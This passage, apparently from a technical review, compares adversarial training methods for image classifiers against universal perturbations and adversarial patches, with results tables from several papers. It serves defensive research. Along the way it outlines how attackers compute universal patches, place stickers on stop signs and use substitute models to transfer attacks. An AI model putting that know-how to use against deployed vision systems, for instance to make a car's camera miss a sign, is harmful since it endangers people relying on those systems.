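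Park and colleagues tested this on a PGD-trained network. They took a universal perturbation computed on an ordinary network to make it predict "bird", then gradually increased its strength. The ordinary network predicted "bird" more often as the strength increased, but the PGD-trained network didn't respond at any strength. They fooled the PGD-trained network by computing a new universal perturbation with a length of 30, five times the training budget, though a shorter one might also work. They report the test for only one target class. Still, it is direct evidence that PGD training can remove a network's response to patterns that work on an ordinary network.

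The universal perturbations that fool PGD-trained networks don't always look like objects, though. On ImageNet, Mummadi and colleagues found that these perturbations still resembled high-frequency noise. They became much smoother only against networks trained with shared perturbations.

### Errors spread over many classes

Defended networks also make different mistakes from undefended ones under a universal attack. Mummadi and colleagues added a universal perturbation to images from their 200-class ImageNet subset and counted the predicted classes. The undefended network put nearly all misclassified images into the same wrong class, even though the attack was untargeted. PGD-trained networks spread their predictions over many more classes.

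This is one of the few observations made on PGD-trained networks, and it matters for the feature account. On an undefended network, the perturbation acts like a strong picture of one class, and the network responds to it almost regardless of the underlying image. If the errors depend on the image, as they seem to after PGD training, no single pattern dominates to the same extent. The perturbation may instead make each image harder to recognise, so that the network confuses it with whatever it resembles.

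The size of the perturbations could also explain part of the difference. Each network received its own universal perturbation, and fooling a defended network takes a much larger one, which may hide more of the image. Comparing the networks at several error rates would help test this, but Mummadi and colleagues show the predictions only as bar charts for a few networks. They also caution against applying conclusions about undefended networks to defended ones. Jetley and colleagues suggested that networks are vulnerable to universal perturbations in the same directions they need for correct classification. Mummadi and colleagues think researchers should check this again on defended networks, because it relied on errors falling into one class.

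### Adding structure and erasing it

A per-input attacker can see the image and remove parts of it. Suppose an edge in a photograph runs between a dark pixel of value 100 and a bright one of value 116. With a budget of 8, the attacker can set both pixels to 108, which removes the edge.

A universal attacker who adds the same +8 and −8 to every image gets different results on different images. In an image where the bright pixel comes first, the values go from 116 and 100 to 124 and 92, so the edge becomes twice as strong. In an image where both pixels start at 108, the perturbation creates an edge. Over many images, the erasing and strengthening largely cancel out, leaving the added pattern.

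Mummadi and colleagues illustrate this with a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The attacker wants it to output the labels of a different scene, the target. The per-input perturbation added some vegetation from the target scene and weakened edges in the real one, such as those of windowsills. The universal perturbation was computed without information about these edges, so it couldn't weaken them. Instead, it added stronger patterns from the target scene.

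A network can therefore resist one kind of attack but not the other. If it ignores faint added patterns but relies on faint edges to recognise objects, universal perturbations will do little to it, while a per-input attacker can erase the edges and cause many errors. Training only on universal perturbations would tend to produce such a network, because one perturbation can't erase the details of many images at once. Training on per-input perturbations exposes the network to both adding and erasing, so it should give some protection against universal attacks too, even if the network never learns to cope fully with erased details. Mummadi and colleagues found this split in street-scene networks, where different training methods worked best against per-input and universal attacks.

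The explanation is plausible but rests on thin evidence. The illustration shows one image and a network trained with shared perturbations rather than PGD. Nobody measured how much of a per-input attack's success comes from erasing. The contrast also isn't absolute, because a universal perturbation could weaken structure that photographs have in common, such as sky at the top and road at the bottom. Zhang and colleagues' correlations suggest that a strong added pattern can also hide the image's own features from the network without removing them from the picture. One way to test the account would be to split per-input perturbations on a PGD-trained network into the parts that weaken existing edges and the parts that add new ones, and measure the effect of each.

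### Weaknesses shared between models

Adversarial training may also create new weaknesses. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet and tested how well perturbations made on one model work on another. For the main comparison, they made perturbations on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each architecture. They used 2,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16.

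| Model used to make the perturbations | Accuracy of ordinary targets (%) | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 32.88 | 48.09 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58 | 13.16 |

Perturbations made on adversarially trained models transferred better to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, and the difference was largest for the adversarially trained ones. The researchers attribute this to adversarial training making different models rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. When they mapped which pixels influenced the predictions, the most influential ones for an adversarially trained model were on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while those for the ordinary version were in feather texture and patches of background. An attack that disrupts the head and legs is then likely to fool other models that rely on them.

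Awad and colleagues call these "universal vulnerabilities", but they mean that the vulnerabilities extend across models. They made each perturbation for a single image and didn't test it on others. A perturbation that makes 16 models misclassify one photograph of an ostrich may have no effect on a photograph of a bus. The study therefore provides no evidence that adversarial training makes universal perturbations more effective.

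The settings also limit what the experiment shows about PGD training. The models were trained with "free" adversarial training, a variant that takes less compute because it updates the weights and the perturbations from the same gradient computation. The training budget was 2, while the attack budget was 16. One of the models, DenseNet121, had only 8.14 percent accuracy under per-input PGD at a budget of 5, so it had little robustness left to lose at 16. The low accuracy in the table mostly shows that a good substitute model lets an attacker exploit this weakness without access to the target.

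For universal perturbations, the closest evidence is again Park and colleagues' small experiment. The perturbation computed on the ordinary network failed on the PGD-trained one, but the one computed on the PGD-trained network also fooled the ordinary network, even at reduced strength. If this pattern holds generally, perturbations from ordinary networks, such as those Weng and colleagues used, are a weak test of a robust model. Computing them on a different adversarially trained network would be a tougher test, and it wouldn't require the target's own gradients.

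## Does training on universal perturbations work better, and what does it cost?

Networks trained on universal perturbations are usually more accurate than PGD-trained ones, both on clean images and under universal attack, and training them can take a quarter of the compute. But they are much weaker against per-input attacks. The size of the advantage varies a lot between experiments, partly because some researchers tried much harder than others to break their networks.

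### One perturbation carried through training

Universal adversarial training replaces the per-image maximum in PGD training with a single maximum for the whole dataset:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i+v, y_i).$$

Solving the inner problem properly would mean computing a new universal perturbation after every weight update, which could take hundreds of steps each time. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this by never starting over. One weight update changes the network only slightly, so a perturbation that worked before the update should still nearly work after it. On CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

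1. Draw a batch of 128 images and add the current $v$ to all of them.
2. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.
3. Average the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ over the batch, and move every value of $v$ by the full budget of 8 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip $v$ to the budget and keep it for the next batch.

The step in $v$ is very coarse. If $v$ starts at zero, each of its values can only be −8, 0 or 8. A value at 8 stays there when the gradient is positive and drops to 0 when the gradient is negative. But $v$ is updated 80,000 times over the run, once for every update of the weights.

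Updating $v$ with the sign of the gradient worked better than updating it in proportion to the gradient. Proportional steps barely changed the network's accuracy, so it was training against very weak perturbations, and it ended up relatively vulnerable to universal attacks. Updating $v$ with the Adam optimiser worked about as well as the sign step.

Each training step needs two gradient computations, one for the weights and one for $v$, so training takes twice as long as usual. Shafahi and colleagues also tried a variant that gets both gradients from the same computation and takes hardly any longer than ordinary training. The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8.

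| Training | Compute (ordinary = 1) | Clean accuracy (%) | Universal robust accuracy (%) | Accuracy under per-input PGD (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| PGD, seven steps | about 8 | 87.25 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
| Universal, sign step | 2 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.21 |
| Universal, Adam | about 2 | 94.28 | 91.6 | 2.57 |
| Universal, low-cost | about 1 | 93.5 | 86.1 | not reported |

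Under universal attack, universal training gives accuracy 5.7 points higher than PGD training, entirely because it preserves more clean accuracy. PGD training lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points, and universal training by less than 2. The universal perturbation then lowers accuracy by 1.7 points for the universally trained network and 1.15 for the PGD-trained one. PGD training makes the network resist a great many perturbations that no universal attacker could use, and this seems to reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

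The low-compute variant matches PGD training under universal attack with about an eighth of the compute, and its clean accuracy is 6 points higher. This makes it a very good choice for someone concerned only with universal attacks on CIFAR-10 at this budget.

A small later experiment found a similar trade-off. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) computed universal perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, as a sticker on a lens might need to. Training a CIFAR-10 network on these perturbations took 12 minutes and gave 90.1 percent clean accuracy, compared with 48 minutes and 83.5 percent for standard adversarial training. Xu and Singh then measured how often a randomly transformed perturbation still fooled each network on most images. This happened only 0.4 percent of the time after universal training and 0.2 percent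 after standard training. The measure is lenient, since a perturbation that fools the network on half the images counts as a failed attack. Xu and Singh call the study preliminary.

### ImageNet at a budget of 10

Universal training needs so little compute that Shafahi and colleagues could run it on all of ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 10, a setting where they considered per-input training impossible. They started with AlexNet, an old and fairly weak network, and trained it for 90 passes through the data.

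| AlexNet training | Clean accuracy (%) | Universal robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 56.4 | 3.9 |
| Universal, sign step | 49.5 | 42.0 |
| Universal, low-cost | 48.4 | 28.3 |

The protection is substantial, but clean accuracy falls by 7 points, more than on CIFAR-10, and the attack lowers it by another 7.5. The variant that uses less compute does clearly worse here, losing slightly more clean accuracy and then another 20 points under attack.

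They also trained a 101-layer residual network and report 74.43 percent accuracy for it, compared with 7.23 percent for an ordinary network of the same kind under universal attack. This would be an excellent result, since good networks of that size and period scored in the high seventies on clean images. But the paper doesn't give a separate clean accuracy for the hardened network, so we don't know how much accuracy the defence loses on clean images.

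### Little protection against per-input attacks

A network can resist every universal perturbation and still misclassify every image when an attacker perturbs each one separately. Universally trained networks come fairly close to this. Under per-input PGD, the sign-step network has 17.21 percent accuracy and the Adam version has 2.57 percent. The two perform almost the same under universal attacks, so a universal test is a poor guide to per-input robustness.

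Accuracy of 17 percent under PGD is still more than might be expected from a network that never trained on per-input perturbations. A network trained with per-input FGSM, which takes about the same compute, had 0.0 percent accuracy under PGD. Universal training may do better because a single perturbation shared by all images can't reveal an image's label, so the network has no shortcut of the kind that FGSM training may offer.

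Attacks made on the universally trained network also transferred very well to other models. Shafahi and colleagues computed per-input perturbations on it, which cut the accuracy of the ordinary network and two FGSM-trained networks to between 20 and 23 percent. Perturbations made on the PGD-trained network left the same three networks with 70 to 77 percent. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 76.3 percent under perturbations made on the universally trained network, compared with 84.1 percent under those made on the ordinary network. An attacker without access to the target could therefore benefit from first training a substitute on universal perturbations.

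### Sharing a perturbation within a group

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated once per step could keep up with the changing weights. Their alternative, shared adversarial training, computes new perturbations for every batch, as PGD training does, but applies each one to several images. With a batch of 128 images and groups of 64, the attack computes two perturbations instead of 128. At each PGD step, it averages the gradients within each group and uses the average to update that group's perturbation.

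Let $\rho^{(s)}$ be the expected loss when each group of $s$ images receives its own worst shared perturbation, and let $d$ be the batch size. Then

$$\rho_{\text{adv}} = \rho^{(1)} \ge \rho^{(2)} \ge \rho^{(4)} \ge \dots \ge \rho^{(d)} \ge \rho_{\text{uni}}.$$

If two groups are merged, the perturbation that is worst for the merged group could also be used on each group separately, so choosing a perturbation for each group can do at least as much damage as sharing one. The last step holds for the same reason, because every batch could use the universal perturbation.

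The earlier example with images A to D illustrates the chain. Perturbation $p$ fools the model on A and B, $q$ on C, and $r$ on D. If each image gets its own perturbation, the attacker can cause four errors. If A and B share one perturbation and C and D share another, the attacker can cause three errors, two with $p$ and one with $q$ or $r$. If all four images share one perturbation, the attacker can cause at most two errors, by choosing $p$.

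PGD training minimises the loosest bound in the chain, and sharing each perturbation across a larger group of images brings the bound closer to the universal risk. As with the original inequality, this assumes that the attack finds nearly the worst perturbation each time. A shared perturbation isn't necessarily a good universal one, because the attack fits it to 64 particular images and it may be much less effective on others.

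The extra protection requires no extra compute. A pass through CIFAR-10 took 189 seconds with either shared or standard adversarial training, and 3,118 seconds with an older defence that retrains on stored DeepFool perturbations. Benz, Zhang and colleagues, whose own method appears below, say shared training is 20 times slower than normal training. That seems too high for these settings, because four attack steps and one weight update should take about five times as long as normal training.

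### What sharing gains at equal clean accuracy

With the same training budget, sharing perturbations across images makes a network less robust to universal attacks. At a budget of 8 with 90 percent of the weight on adversarial images, a network given standard adversarial training withstood universal perturbations up to 50.6 and had 82.97 percent clean accuracy. A network trained on perturbations shared across groups of 64 images withstood them only up to 32.9 but had 91.42 percent clean accuracy. Shared perturbations are weaker, so training on them reduces accuracy less, which lets the defender train with a larger budget.

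A fair comparison therefore has to hold clean accuracy fixed. Mummadi and colleagues trained 36 CIFAR-10 networks for each group size. The table shows the largest universal perturbation budget withstood by any network with at least a given clean accuracy, using the 75 percent error measure. The undefended network had 93.25 percent clean accuracy and withstood a budget of 14.9.

| Clean accuracy of at least (%) | Standard PGD training | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
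|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 93.25 | none | none | 22.7 |
| 92 | 28.1 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 91 | 32.9 | 32.6 | 38.1 |
| 90 | 33.6 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| 89 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| 85 | 46.1 | 45.1 | 51.1 |
| 80 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 54.0 |

Training with groups of 64 beats standard training by up to 5.5 steps, but the advantage disappears once clean accuracy falls to around 80 percent. Groups of 8 are no better than standard training overall. The first row is probably the most useful, because only groups of 64 improved robustness without any loss of clean accuracy. The differences are modest next to the jump from 14.9 to the thirties that standard training already gives, and the scores are as noisy as before, with one run per setting.

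The experiments on the 200-class ImageNet subset used groups of 32. Among networks with at least 70 percent clean accuracy, the best score was 28.9 with sharing and 23.9 without. At 74 percent or more, the best scores were nearly equal, at 19.7 with sharing and 20.2 without. One network trained with sharing had nearly the same clean accuracy as the undefended network (77.41 against 77.57 percent) and withstood 14.9, compared with 8.4 for the undefended network.

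### Street scenes

Mummadi and colleagues' street-scene networks, which label every pixel as road, car, vegetation and so on, show the sharpest contrast between the two kinds of robustness. Mummadi and colleagues used 2,975 training and 500 validation images from Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken from cars in cities, and reduced them to 1,024 by 512 pixels.

Their undefended network scored 49.3 percent on intersection over union, which is the overlap between the pixels the network assigned to a class and the pixels that belong to it, divided by their combined area. They then fine-tuned the network for 20 passes in two ways, choosing settings so that both versions would score about 45 percent on clean images. Standard adversarial training used a budget of 8 and gave adversarial images a weight of 0.5. Shared training used a budget of 30 and a weight of 0.7, and put all five images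 of a batch into one group.

The main attacks were designed to make the model predict the labels of one fixed target scene. They counted as successful when an average of 95 percent of the predicted pixels matched those labels. The researchers also ran universal attacks designed only to cause errors. As in their classification experiments, they searched for the smallest budget that worked.

| | No defence | Standard adversarial training | Shared adversarial training |
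|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean score (%) | 49.3 | about 45 | about 45 |
| Budget for a per-input attack, fixed scene | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Budget for a universal attack, fixed scene | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Budget for a universal attack, any errors | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |

At roughly the same clean performance as standard adversarial training, shared adversarial training nearly doubles the size of the universal perturbation an attacker needs, but nearly halves the size needed for a per-input attack. That per-input size is still double what an attacker needs against an undefended model. The difference fits Mummadi and colleagues' account of adding and erasing structure. A perturbation of 111.7 is more than two fifths of the pixel range, and its patterns of the target scene dominate the picture.

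The result could partly reflect the training budgets, 30 for one network and 8 for the other. A standard network trained at 30 would probably resist universal attacks better than this one, but its clean score would probably fall well below 45 percent, making the comparison unequal. The universal tests also used only 16 images, though each contains half a million labelled pixels. The researchers trained only one network per method, so how much the figures would vary between runs is unclear. Still, chance is unlikely to explain differences of almost a factor of two in opposite directions.

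### One perturbation per class

A universal perturbation lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that accuracy fell for every class except birds. This is what one would expect if the perturbation makes every image look like a bird to the network, since real birds would still get the right label. Training against this perturbation gives the network little practice with birds or with perturbations that resemble other classes.

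Their remedy is to keep one perturbation per class, so that during training every cat image receives the current cat perturbation. The algorithm updates the perturbations and the weights together, using gradients from a single computation, so it should take about as long as the fast variant above. An attacker couldn't use these perturbations as intended, because choosing the right one requires the correct label. They still help a defender, because the worst loss under class-wise perturbations is at least as high as under a single one. It is therefore another upper bound on the universal risk, and a closer one than the adversarial risk.

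Benz and colleagues trained wide residual networks in four ways and attacked them at a budget of 8.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | CIFAR-10: universal attack (%) | CIFAR-100: clean (%) | CIFAR-100: universal attack (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 20.2 | 81.9 | 5.4 |
| PGD | 86.8 | 86.1 | 60.5 | 59.8 |
| One universal perturbation | 94.4 | 89.8 | 76.0 | 71.8 |
| One perturbation per class | 94.9 | 94.8 | 77.1 | 74.0 |

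In the PGD row, a separately trained network reproduces the 86.1 percent that Shafahi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, PGD training again lost the least accuracy to the attack, 0.7 points, but it reduced clean accuracy by 21 points. The advantage of training on universal perturbations grew from about 9 points on CIFAR-10 to 14 on CIFAR-100, which has more classes.

Class-wise training also made the results more even across classes. Birds, cats, deer and dogs were still the weakest classes, but they did far better than after training with a single perturbation.

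A drop of 0.1 points makes the network look almost immune, but this may be because the attack was weak. It left the ordinary wide network with 20.2 percent accuracy, whereas Shafahi and colleagues reduced theirs to 9.2 percent. On ten classes chosen from ImageNet, it left an ordinary wide network with 49.6 percent. Class-wise training raised that to 90.4 percent and training with one perturbation raised it to 81.3, but the test wasn't demanding, since the attack failed on about half the images even without a defense.

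Later work has kept the idea of separate perturbations. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a method based on the curvature of the decision boundary. A perturbation that has to work on every class contains much that is irrelevant to any given image, and training on it can bend the boundary outward and cause new errors. The method therefore builds a separate mask for each class. It also runs the attack and the weight updates in parallel to save time. The survey reports that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method is more accurate under universal attack than earlier defences and takes less time to train.

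### A thousand perturbations instead of one

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training*, argue that one slowly changing perturbation is too weak an attack to train against. With 200 classes, a perturbation can succeed in at least 200 ways, one for each class it could resemble. A single perturbation will probably settle on one of these, and the network will learn to ignore that one while remaining vulnerable to the others.

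Their method stores 1,000 perturbations. Each has a fixed target class and a fixed step size, so that they don't all converge on the same weakness. For every training image, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick five stored perturbations at random and keep the one that causes the highest loss on this image.
2. Refine it with five gradient steps on this image, towards the perturbation's target class.
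3. Train the network on the image with the refined perturbation and the correct label.
4. Move the stored perturbation a quarter of the way towards the refined one.

If the stored value at some pixel is 8 and the refined value is 12, the new stored value is 9. "Meta-learning" here means that the stored perturbations are good starting points rather than finished attacks. Five steps from a good starting point can produce a stronger attack than five from a random one. Training takes about as long as PGD training with five steps, plus five faster passes to choose the perturbation.

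The method is something of a hybrid because the refinement in step 2 uses a single image, much as Democratic Training by Sun and colleagues does for its per-input perturbations.

Metzen and colleagues tested full-image perturbations with a budget of 20 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Their evaluation was unusually thorough, with attacks of 2,500 steps and 21 combinations of step size and momentum. They started some attacks from random noise and others from real images, and restricted some to smooth patterns. They also attacked each network throughout its training and reused the best perturbations from earlier stages. All figures are averages of five training runs.

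| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacks from a random start (%) | Strongest of all attacks (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 55 | 3 | 3 |
| PGD | 48 | 33 | 21 |
| One universal perturbation | 46 | 23 | 17 |
| 1,000 perturbations | 48 | 42 | 39 |

Training with the large set gives almost twice the accuracy of PGD training under the strongest attack, with the same clean accuracy. Training with one perturbation comes last among the defences, which reverses the CIFAR results. New attacks left the resulting network with 23 percent accuracy, but perturbations saved from earlier in its training reduced this to 17 percent, so harmful perturbations still existed that new attacks no longer found. In separate experiments with patches, going back to one gradient step or to fully replacing the stored perturbation also reduced robustness.

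The evaluation affects measured accuracy as much as the training method does. If the attack search had used only random starts, accuracy after PGD training would have appeared to be 33 percent instead of 21. Neither Shafahi and colleagues nor Benz and colleagues reported a search as wide as the one used here, so their accuracy figures for universal training may be too high. Their figures for PGD training may be too high as well, and this experiment doesn't show which would fall further under a wider search.

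The two baselines may also have done badly for avoidable reasons. Shafahi and colleagues moved the perturbation by the full budget at each step and found that weaker updates produced less robust networks. Metzen and colleagues moved it by about 2.6, an eighth of their budget of 20. For PGD training, they drew a random step size for each image, and half of the draws were below 0.4. Five steps of that size move a pixel by less than 2, so many of the training attacks barely left their random starting points. The 1,000 stored perturbations use the same range of step sizes, but they can accumulate small steps over all of training. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines are sensitive to step size and might improve with better values. The figures are good evidence for using a large and varied set, but weaker evidence that one perturbation can't work or that PGD training is limited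 to 21 percent.

### Training for a guarantee

None of these defences has a useful proof of robustness. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, Xu and Singh could certify less than 2 percent universal robust accuracy for universal and class-wise training, barely above the 0.0 percent for PGD training.

Certified training aims to produce a network whose robustness can be proved. Earlier methods do this for per-input attacks by applying interval bound propagation to a small box around a perturbed image and training the network to rank the correct class first across the whole box. Xu and Singh adapted one of these methods, SABR, to universal attacks. A perturbation that fools the network on only one image is no use to a universal attacker, and one that fools it on image $i$ and at least one other image is already among the perturbations that work on the other images. The network therefore needs to classify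 image $i$ correctly under perturbations made for other images, but not under those made for image $i$ itself.

Their method, CITRUS, draws a batch of five images and runs PGD on each to get perturbations $v_1$ to $v_5$. The loss for image $i$ is then

$$\sum_{j \ne i} L_{\text{IBP}}(x_i + v_j,\, y_i,\, \tau),$$

where $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the loss for the worst scores that interval bound propagation allows in a box of radius $\tau$ around the perturbed image. The first image, for instance, trains on $v_2$ to $v_5$ and never on $v_1$. A few small boxes can't cover every harmful perturbation, so the training alone proves nothing. The guarantee comes from running the verifier on the finished network.

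| CIFAR-10 training at a budget of 8 | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified universal accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| SABR (per-input) | 52.38 | 41.57 |
| TAPS (per-input) | 52.82 | 40.90 |
| CITRUS | 63.12 | 39.88 |
| CITRUS, with each image's own perturbation added | 50.24 | 40.06 |
| One universal perturbation, no certified training | 94.28 | 0.87 |
| One perturbation per class, no certified training | 94.91 | 1.51 |

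CITRUS gains about 10 points of clean accuracy over the per-input methods and loses less than 2 points of certified accuracy. The fourth row is the most informative because it changes only one thing, adding each image's own perturbation. This lowers clean accuracy by 13 points and raises certified accuracy by 0.2. Per-input certified training apparently loses clean accuracy mostly because it defends against attacks that a universal attacker can't carry out, much as in the comparison between PGD and universal training.

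At smaller budgets, the method has higher clean and certified accuracy than TAPS. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2, it has 83.45 percent clean and 66.98 percent certified accuracy, compared with 79.76 and 66.62 percent for TAPS. On Tiny ImageNet at a budget of 1, the figures are 35.62 and 26.27 percent, compared with 28.98 and 24.71 percent.

The guarantee has other drawbacks. A network with the guarantee had 63 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 30 points below the networks that Shafahi and colleagues and Benz and colleagues hardened without one. Training took 1,185 minutes, compared with about 238 for SABR on the same computer, and the time grows with the square of the batch size because the method pairs each image with every other image's perturbation. Xu and Singh warn that their method could give users a false sense of security where per-input attacks are feasible.

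## Does PGD training help against patches and other patterns it was not trained on?

PGD training gives unreliable protection against universal patches. In one of the few direct tests, it helped traffic-sign networks but made face-recognition networks more vulnerable to small patches. Training on patches works much better, even if each training patch is made for only one image.

### Why a patch falls outside the guarantee

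Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the universal patch as an attack that doesn't try to be invisible. The attacker replaces a small region of the image and may give its pixels any values. To make one patch work in many scenes, the attacker computes

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log P\big(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big],$$

where $A$ scales and rotates the patch $p$ according to $t$ and pastes it into image $x$ at position $l$. Image, position, scale and rotation are all random, and $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants. In one demonstration, a network was 97 percent confident that a photograph of a tabletop showed a banana. When the researchers put a printed patch on the table, the network was 99 percent confident that it saw a toaster.

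Brown and colleagues suggest that the attack works because a photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a classifier must learn to pick out the most prominent object. A good patch is more prominent to the network than the real objects in the photograph.

Patches are far from the perturbations used in PGD training. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5 percent of a 224-by-224 photograph. Suppose it shifts each of the 7,500 colour values beneath it by 128, for a total change of 960,000. A full-image perturbation with a budget of 8 can shift all 150,528 values by 8, for a total of about 1.2 million. The patch changes the image less in total, but each of its shifts is 16 times the budget. Including every possible patch would require a budget of 255, the full range of a colour value, which would let an attacker replace the whole photograph.

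Robustness to small full-image perturbations therefore does not guarantee robustness to patches. However, a model that is robust to patches fitted to each image is also robust to universal patches of the same size and with the same allowed positions.

### Universal patches against PGD-trained networks

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested PGD-trained networks on recognising ten people from face photographs and on telling apart 16 kinds of traffic sign. Some networks trained at a fixed budget of 4 or 8, while others started at 4 and doubled the budget in stages, up to 32. The researchers then computed universal patches aimed at one class, using 27 face images or 15 sign images, and pasted the patches into images at random positions.

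The table shows accuracy for patches of different sizes. It includes the researchers' own method, which trains on adversarial rectangles.

| Task and training | No patch (%) | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faces, ordinary | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Faces, PGD at 4 (50 steps) | 90.3 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 36.0 | 28.9 | 16.1 |
| Faces, PGD in stages to 16 | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
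| Faces, rectangles | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Signs, ordinary | 98.4 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Signs, PGD at 8 | 95.6 | 76.7 | 62.9 | 46.6 | 37.4 | 25.1 |
| Signs, PGD in stages to 16 | 96.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 | 66.1 | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| Signs, rectangles | 94.7 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 58.7 |

All eight PGD-trained face networks in the study were less accurate than the ordinary network when a patch covered 5 percent of the image. When it covered 20 percent or more, all eight were more accurate, but even the best got fewer than a third of the faces right. On traffic signs, PGD training with a budget raised in stages to 16 helped at every patch size, and it improved accuracy by 25 points at a patch size of 15 percent. Training at a fixed budget of 8 helped much less.

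The PGD-trained face network did learn to resist the attack it was trained on, so failed training doesn't explain its poor results against patches. When Wu and colleagues attacked each face separately with 20 PGD steps at a budget of 8, the network trained in stages up to a budget of 16 was 73.6 percent accurate, while the ordinary network scored zero.

Image size may partly explain the difference between the tasks. The face images are 224 pixels wide and the sign images 32, so a patch covering 5 percent of the image lets the attacker choose about 7,500 colour values on a face and about 150 on a sign. But the tasks also differ in architecture and in how much the images vary, and nobody has tested these factors separately.

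### Losing the object without seeing the toaster

A patch can cause errors by covering part of the object. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these errors from those caused by the adversarial pattern, but the targeted attack success rate can help.

In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used three undefended networks to compute ten universal patches. Each patch was 50 by 50 pixels and aimed at a different class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They pasted the patches into 5,000 ImageNet photographs with random shifts and rotations, then tested 127 networks on the altered photographs.

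Adversarially trained networks lost about as much accuracy as ordinary networks that the attacker hadn't used to compute the patches, but the adversarially trained ones almost never predicted the attacker's class. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that a universal perturbation computed on an ordinary network failed to make a PGD-trained network predict "bird". Adversarial training seems to remove the response to a pattern computed on another network, but the patch still interferes with recognition of the real object.

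PGD training may protect less against targeted errors than these results suggest, because Pintor and colleagues made the patches on undefended networks. A patch computed on an adversarially trained network could well succeed more often. The loss of accuracy matters more than the targeted success rate to an attacker who only wants a camera to miss a stop sign, since any error is enough.

### Patches fitted to a single image

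Two other attacks in Wu and colleagues' study fit the pattern to each image, which makes them stronger than universal patches of the same shape. One puts an adversarial pattern on eyeglass frames that cover 6.5 percent of a face photograph. The PGD-trained network that resisted it best was less than 40 percent accurate under strong attacks and less than 70 percent accurate on clean images.

The other attack puts several small stickers on a stop sign. After 1,000 attack steps, the ordinary network recognised 25 percent of the signs, and the best PGD-trained network recognised 42.5 percent. The test used only 40 signs, so the difference is seven signs. Training on rectangles raised accuracy to 90.5 percent, averaged over several runs, although the stickers are shaped differently from the rectangles.

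For each training image, that method slides a plain grey rectangle across the image to find the position where it raises the loss most, then runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position. The rectangles used to train the face network covered about 10 percent of the image. In the table above, that network was 81.2 percent accurate when a universal patch covered twice that area, but only 24.2 percent accurate when the patch covered a quarter of the image. As with PGD training, the protection extends somewhat beyond the size used in training and then drops sharply.

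Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, let the patch move while the attack computed its pixels. After each step, the attack tried shifting the patch by two pixels in each direction and kept the shift that raised the loss most. The patches were 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 images, about 6 percent of the area, and had to stay out of the central 10-by-10 square so that they wouldn't hide the object. Half of the images in each training batch were clean.

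| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error on clean images (%) | Error under patches fitted to each image (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 9.7 | 100.0 |
| Patches with random pixels | 9.1 | 99.9 |
| Adversarial patches, random position | 9.1 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial patches, optimised position | 8.8 | 45.1 |

Training on patches of random pixels gave almost no protection, so covering part of the image during training isn't enough. Patch training didn't reduce clean accuracy, unlike PGD training on small full-image perturbations. Rao and colleagues suggest that images with patches are so different from clean ones that training on them doesn't interfere with normal classification.

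They also tested a universal patch aimed at one class. It caused 74.8 percent error on the ordinary network but only 9.1 percent on the network trained on patches with optimised positions, about the same as that network's error on clean images. Patches fitted to individual images still caused 45.1 percent error on the trained network. Shafahi and colleagues found a similar gap between universal and per-image attacks when they tested a PGD-trained network with full-image perturbations. Per-input training can therefore protect well against universal patches, as long as it uses patches.

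However, the universal test was much easier to withstand. Its patch stayed in one position and targeted a single class, whereas an image counted as lost in the per-image figure if any of 33 attack runs succeeded. Trying more positions and target classes might produce a stronger universal patch.

### Meta adversarial training with patches

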